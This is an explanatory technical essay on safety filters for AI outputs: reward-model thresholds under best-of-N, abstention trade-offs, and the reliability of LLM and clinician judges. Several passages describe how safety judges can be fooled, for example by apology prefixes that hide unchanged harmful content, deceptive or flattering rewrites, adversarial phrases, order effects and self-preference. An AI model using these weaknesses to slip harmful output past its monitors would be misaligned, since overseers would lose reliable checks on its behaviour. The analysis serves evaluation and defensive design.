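With one sample per prompt, the reward model scored 104 unacceptable responses above zero. With best-of-32, that number rose to 210. Another version used a rising threshold. It generated 16 responses and released the best one if it scored above 0.60. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and required the best of all 32 to score above 0.75. This reduced the number to 63.

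| | Best of 32, threshold of zero | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, released | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, released | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, rejected | 177 | 336 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The paper reports 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000. The reported precision of 88.0% fits these counts, since 1,539 of the 1,749 released responses were acceptable. The paper does not explain whether the researchers used 2,000 prompts or counted 1,000 prompts twice.

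The paper calls the first column standard best-of-N, but that column counts a response as accepted only if it scores above zero. Ordinary best-of-N would also have returned the responses in the two "rejected" rows, for a total of 387 unacceptable responses. A threshold of zero already rejects 177 of these, along with only 74 acceptable responses.

The rising threshold prevented many more, but it made the system abstain in 884 of the 2,000 cases (44%). In 548 of those cases, the best response was acceptable. Rho and Lee report that the mean true score barely fell, from 0.486 to 0.466. A stricter threshold should raise the mean among released responses, so the 0.466 probably includes rejected responses.

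Whether the stricter, rising threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false acceptance is. If each acceptable release adds 1 to the score and each unacceptable one subtracts λ, the threshold of zero scores 1,539 − 210λ and the rising threshold scores 1,053 − 63λ. The rising threshold is better when λ is above about 3.3. At λ = 9, it scores 486, while the threshold of zero scores −351, which is worse than releasing nothing.

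These results do not show how much of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold for N. A fixed threshold of 0.6, for example, would also have reduced false acceptances and increased abstentions.

The same procedure can save time if the threshold stays at zero and the system stops as soon as a batch of 16 contains a response that passes. This reduced the average time per prompt from 8.0 to 6.2 seconds and resulted in 225 false acceptances.

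### Why "none" becomes less likely in a larger set

In the choice model, the probability of choosing "none" falls as the number of responses grows, even if the responses are no better. If every response scores −2, this probability is 79% with two responses and 32% with 16.

The cause is the assumption that the errors are independent. Each response gets its own random error, so a larger set is more likely to contain one with a large positive error. The highest of N independent Gumbel utilities with the same average appeal has the same distribution as a single one raised by ln N. Sixteen responses at −2 are therefore equivalent to one response at −2 + 2.77 = 0.77, which is above the line.

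This is plausible if the 16 responses are very different and an annotator might like any of them, but implausible if all 16 recommend the same poisonous mixture, because an annotator who rejects one will probably reject the rest. If the responses all had identical errors, the probability of "none" would stay at 88% however many there were.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis et al., 2025) illustrates the assumption with a classic example about buses. Suppose commuters are equally likely to choose a red bus or a blue one, and a second company adds an identical red bus. With independent errors, each of the three buses gets a third of the commuters, so the red buses' share rises from a half to two-thirds even though nobody's taste has changed. The underlying property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two options do not depend on what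 else is available.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that the correlation between errors cannot be inferred from comparisons between pairs. If all options have the same average appeal, each wins half of its comparisons whatever the correlation. Choices among three options do contain this information, but the proof also uses the choice probabilities for each pair of options. Rho and Lee's annotators choose among three options, counting "none", so a developer would also need to collect some choices with one of the options removed.

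Similarity between responses seems to affect people's choices. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. When the two models were versions of the same model, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Shared errors would explain this, because they cancel in the comparison and make the real difference easier to see.

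The effect on "none" can be estimated with a nested logit, a choice model that allows similar options to share part of their error:

P(none) = 1 / (1 + N^λ · exp(s))

Here all N responses have the score s, and λ now measures how independent their errors are: it is 1 when the errors are independent and approaches 0 as they become identical. The multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to λ = 1/1.37 = 0.73. For 16 responses that each score −2, the probability of "none" is then 49%, compared with 32% if the errors are independent and 88% if they are identical.

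This is only a rough guide, because Arena scores models across many prompts, while a reward model scores responses to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues also had four language models choose among three answers. When they pooled choices over all prompts, a near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it resembled, as in the bus example. Within individual prompts, the average effect was smaller and its confidence interval included zero. In human comparisons of summaries written by the same model, they found a multiplier of 1.17, but it was not clear in the training part of that dataset alone. They consider the question unresolved for reward models.

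Shared errors can also distort the scores that a reward model learns. Suppose annotators see two identical responses that lie exactly on the acceptance line, so they reject both half the time. The choice model's rejection probability, 1/(1 + 2 · exp(s)), matches this rate when the learned score s is −0.69, so the filter treats a borderline response as below the line. With 16 identical responses, the learned score would be −2.77.

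Judging each response separately avoids this distortion. The probability of accepting a response is σ(s), which doesn't depend on the errors for other responses, so correlations between errors don't affect it. The threshold still has to rise with N, because checking more responses gives the filter more chances to make an error.

### When annotators' standards change

A score of zero reflects annotators' tolerance rather than a fixed safety policy, and that tolerance can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found such a change in the same Arena data. Voters on Arena can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and 17% of all votes were "both are bad".

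In 1.26 million votes between unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by 1.9 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. The threshold for an acceptable response therefore shifted without changing how the models ranked.

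Fourteen pairs of models had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share of "both are bad" votes for these pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of about five months. In the outside-option model, this rise is equivalent to lowering every score by 0.5. A reward model trained on the earlier votes would therefore accept some responses that the later voters would reject.

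Harder questions do not seem to explain the increase, since it remained after the researchers controlled for prompt type and difficulty, and individual voters also became stricter over time. The data contain no text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical answers. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws. The votes were about general quality, and annotators' standards might be more stable if they followed a detailed written safety policy.

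Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other models as a reference. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. The average trend fell from 1.4 to 0.2 points a month. A developer could do something similar by asking annotators to label the same fixed set of responses every few months. If they reject more of these responses than before, the standard has probably changed, and the developer can adjust the new labels or move the threshold.

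Regularly collecting new labels is another way to keep a threshold up to date. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) tests this on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. The system proposes one answer and returns it only if its score reaches a threshold. It starts with 512 labelled answers. At each stage of the language model's training, it adds more than a hundred and chooses the threshold again. These labels are for single answers, so a best-of-N filter would need labels for the highest-scoring of N responses, and new labels whenever N changed.

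## The same answers scored and compared: a language model judge and clinicians

The labels used to train a reward model or set a threshold come from human or language model judges. A judge can score each response separately or compare responses with one another. Two studies from 2026 collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers. In one, a language model usually chose better answers when it compared them in pairs than when it scored them. In the other, clinicians often preferred an answer that they had rated no safer than the alternative.

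### GPT-5 as a judge

A language model judge is a general-purpose model that scores or compares responses according to a written prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in this role on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores included in the data, which measured general quality, not safety.

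Over all the responses, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. But when the system returned the response with GPT-5's highest score, it captured only 21.0% of the possible gain:

share of gain captured = (quality of chosen response − average quality) / (quality of best response − average quality)

For example, if four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74. A judge that captures 21% of the possible gain raises this to only about 0.78. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

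### Differences between prompts and within them

A score has two parts: the average score for the prompt, and the response's difference from that average. Best-of-N uses only the second part, because every candidate for a prompt has the same average. In GPT-5's scores, 74% of the variance was between prompts and 26% was within them. In the reference scores, the split was 81% and 19%. The overall correlation combines both parts:

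r(overall) = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r(between) + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r(within)

Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, so the second term contributes only 0.06. The first term must contribute the other 0.41, which implies a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. Even if GPT-5's scores had differed within each prompt purely by chance, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, also had higher correlations overall than within prompts. The best, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69% of the possible gain. Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23 and captured 19%.

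The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the gain rose from 21% to 67%, but GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four similar responses.

### What a threshold would use

The average score of a prompt's responses affects which ones pass a threshold, but not which one best-of-N selects. If every response to a prompt is poor, a low average can put them all below the threshold. By the calculation above, GPT-5's scores tracked differences between prompts better than differences between responses to the same prompt, so they may be more useful for deciding whether to release any response than for choosing which one.

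This is an inference, because Landesberg tested selection and not abstention. The between-prompt correlation could also mislead a developer, because GPT-5 might give low scores on prompts that look difficult even when the responses are good. Nor can a developer use a correlation to set the cut-off, since it stays the same if every score is 20 points too high.

Recalibrating a judge's scores might help when a filter applies a threshold, but it does little to improve selection among candidates. When Landesberg applied isotonic regression to five judges' scores, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of gain captured by selection barely changed.

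The gap between GPT-5's top two scores could not replace a threshold. On prompts where this gap was larger, the best available response was slightly worse on average (a correlation of −0.13). On some of these prompts, every response was mediocre.

### Comparing two responses directly

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Two responses to the same prompt had equal GPT-5 scores 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the reference scores. When responses tie for first place, best-of-N has to choose among them at random.

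Landesberg therefore also showed GPT-5 pairs of responses and asked which was better, with a tie as a third option. The table compares the two methods on the same 7,000 pairs.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of possible gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raise the figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although the reference ranked one higher. Direct comparison picked a winner in 98% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that did not appear in its scores.

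Comparing responses seems to do more than break ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per response, which reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Seeing both responses together probably gives the judge information that repeated scoring does not.

The advantage was less consistent when the judge chose among four responses. Four responses form six pairs, and the system can return the response that wins the most comparisons.

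| Best-of-4 test | Gain captured by scoring | Gain captured by comparing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 3,741 prompts, some pairs missing | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts, all six pairs | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts, all six pairs | 26.2% | 12.3% |

In the first test, almost no prompt had all six comparisons. In the two complete tests, comparing did worse than scoring and used more than twice as many tokens. These tests were small. GPT-5's scores captured 80% of the gain on those 40 prompts but only 21% in the main experiment, so the results depend heavily on the prompts and candidates. A developer would have to test both methods on the responses the filter will see.

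### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, an online platform where more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries judge answers to medical questions. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated individual answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The study counted ratings of −1 (notable problems that could mislead) and −2 (a severe failure) as failures.

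They ranked the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences. The table shows the top three and bottom two of the 12 models.

| Preference rank | Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% |

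The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all 12, and the second-least preferred model had one of the lowest. But the models were tested on different cases. GPT-4o, for example, was one of the models asked to interpret medical images, and it failed on more than half of those tasks. The table therefore does not show which model is safest, and harder cases could explain some of the mismatch between preference and safety.

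The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 on its plot of preference against harmlessness failures, but the figures for the 12 models in its results table give about −0.06. The reported correlation is therefore not reliable evidence in either direction.

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids the problem of different cases. In 5,168 comparisons studied by Elhassan and colleagues, the same clinician chose between the two answers and rated both. For harmlessness, the preferred answer had a lower rating than the other in 4.0% of comparisons (the contradiction rate) and a rating no higher than the other's in 46.0% (the non-informativeness rate). The two ratings were therefore equal in about 42% of comparisons.

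| | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated equal | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

In 19.8% of the comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

These results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because clinicians' ratings and preferences rarely conflicted outright. When a clinician rated one answer as more harmless than the other, they preferred that answer 93% of the time (54 out of 58). However, the same person gave both judgments and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

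The equal ratings are a bigger problem for a filter, because a preference between two equally harmless answers looks the same as one between two equally harmful answers. This matters most in specialties where nearly every answer fails. On electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, 89.9% of 1,226 responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If the comparisons drew evenly on these responses, at least 80% of the pairs must have contained two failures, and any preference in those pairs was for the less bad answer.

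### Length and other features of the preferred answers

Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, which failed on harmlessness more often than shorter ones (49.7% compared with 22.6%). Both rates are above the highest rate for any single model in the main results, 18.0%, so they must have been calculated differently. Only the direction of the difference is useful here, and the difference may arise because difficult cases produce longer answers.

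Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best predicted the clinicians' choices. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features do not help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. It was 0.55 for the harmlessness and accuracy ratings and 0.59 for what they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness). Whether an answer refused or told the patient to seek care made almost no difference.

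The researchers conclude that surface features matter slightly more than safety. But all the features together reached only 0.73, far less than the sum of the two figures, so the two groups contain much of the same information. Clinicians also rated clarity and completeness, and an incomplete medical answer may be unsafe because it leaves out a warning.

As a remedy, the paper proposes reversing a preference whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then ranking the models again. The contradiction rates imply that this would change at most about 6% of the 5,168 comparisons. The new ranking would still be relative, so it couldn't show that both answers in a pair were harmful.

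### Two possible causes of failure

In the clinician study, the preferences came from comparing two answers on overall quality, while the harmlessness ratings came from judging one answer on safety. Either difference could explain why the results diverged. The table shows the four possible combinations of number of answers and criterion.

| | Overall quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which answer is better? | Which answer is safer? |
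| Rating | How good is this answer? | Is this answer safe? |

Each cause can produce a failure by itself. On the drain prompt, a judge told to pick the better response overall might choose clear steps for the poisonous mixture over a vague suggestion to call a plumber. Asking which response is safer would fix this, but asking for a rating of overall quality might not, because the judge could give the clear steps a high score. If every response recommends the mixture, the judge can reject them all only by rating the safety of each one.

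Landesberg used GPT-5 to judge general quality throughout and changed only the format of the judgments. The study shows that comparison can improve the choice between two responses, but it did not test whether a judge notices danger.

### Whether comparison amplifies a judge's biases

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, also kept the question the same and changed only the judging format. They rewrote the losing response in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten response then won about 35% of the time when the judges compared the two responses directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored them separately. The judges were four open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

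A second experiment makes it less likely that scores are little affected by such changes simply because they are insensitive to everything, including real faults. It used responses to formatting instructions, so a program could check whether each response complied. When one response broke an instruction and the researchers made it more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores still identified the better response about as often as before.

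When both responses followed every instruction, their scores tied in 85–93% of cases, but comparisons tied in only 2–7%, even though the judge could choose a tie. These score ties were correct, whereas many of GPT-5's ties were between responses that really differed. A high tie rate alone does not show whether the ties are correct. Ties also matter less to a filter with a threshold, because it can release either of two tied responses if both are acceptable.

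Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better format depends on the responses. They used ordinary pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark and deceptive pairs in which one response looks good but does not follow the instruction. The table shows how often two of their judges agreed with people.

| | Ordinary pairs, scored | Ordinary pairs, compared | Deceptive pairs, scored | Deceptive pairs, compared |
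|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison was better than scoring on ordinary pairs and worse on deceptive ones, but for GPT-4o the loss on deceptive pairs was only two percentage points. Newer models may lose even less, although that was not tested here.

Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts in the comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose. An absolute rule could have used that information to reject the response. They instead kept the comparison, in which the judge must pick a winner, but had it analyse each response separately first. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 36% to 54%.

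*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that separate scoring is easier to fool with adversarial responses than comparison is. That evidence concerns short phrases designed to attack the judge, which ordinary responses rarely contain, so it does not contradict the results on deceptive pairs. But it matters for a filter if a user can get the model to repeat such a phrase in its response.

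### Asking which response is safer

Comparisons remain unreliable when the question is safety rather than quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language model judges which of two responses was safer. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that began with an apology and said that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the copy was unchanged, including any harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie.

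GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the apologetic copy safer, choosing it more often than the original by 97 percentage points. The margin for GPT-4o was 83 points. Cohere's Command R Plus almost always gave the correct verdict, while the smaller Command R tended to choose the original.

The effects were smaller when the two responses came from different models. Adding an apology changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29. Making a response longer without changing its meaning had almost no effect, unlike in the studies of general quality.

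The judges agreed with human annotators on 62–71% of the pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that other researchers have reported higher agreement for absolute safety scores, but on different data. Because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not have their judges rate each response alone, their results don't show that comparison caused the bias. A judge that mistakes an apology for a refusal could also pass a harmful response when rating it alone. As a remedy, they suggest asking more specific questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, and these are absolute questions.

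### How stable absolute safety ratings are

Absolute verdicts can also be inconsistent. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges whether responses were safe, yes or no. The researchers measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

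Alpha was 0.60 for English responses to prompts about violence, crime and similar dangers. It was −0.04 for advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions such as hiring, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time. Most verdicts were "safe", so the judges would often have agreed by chance.

Much of this disagreement may come from one judge's stricter standard. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe because it applied the standard that a language model should not give such advice at all. Six judges form 15 pairs, and five of those include Claude. If the other five judges had always agreed with one another and never with Claude, the raw agreement would have been 67%, not far from the actual 74%. A written policy on whether such advice is allowed might therefore remove much of the disagreement.

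The researchers also had a model rewrite each response about regulated advice or decisions in ten ways. Depending on the judge, the safety verdicts on these versions agreed 78% to 99% of the time. Some of the differences in verdict may have been justified, because some versions endorsed things more confidently and others more cautiously, and a cautious answer about someone's finances may be safer.

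Other inconsistencies were clearer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi translation of a response unsafe because it had no warnings, but called the English original safe. In the study, this judge was better at noticing what a response contained than what it left out. Missing warnings would therefore need a separate check.

Verdicts can also vary on identical input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged the quality of responses to 29 tasks, repeating each judgment 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the repeated comparisons of a pair went against the majority verdict for that pair. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale.

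That much noise can change which responses pass a threshold. If the noise follows a normal curve, a response whose average score is 0.6 below the threshold passes about 16% of the time. Averaging four scores halves the standard deviation and reduces that rate to about 2%. The noise could be larger near a real threshold, because the responses in this study averaged more than 9 out of 10, where scores have little room to vary.

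Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every run. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from physicians, then had each model score and rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The bias persisted when the judges ranked the answers without a scoring rubric. The judges always saw all eight answers together, so the results might differ if they scored each one alone.

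Self-preference could cause more trouble for a threshold than for best-of-N. When one model writes all the candidates and also judges them, as LaMDA did, it may score them all too high. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more unsafe responses pass the threshold. A developer can correct for this by setting the threshold using human safety labels on that model's own responses.
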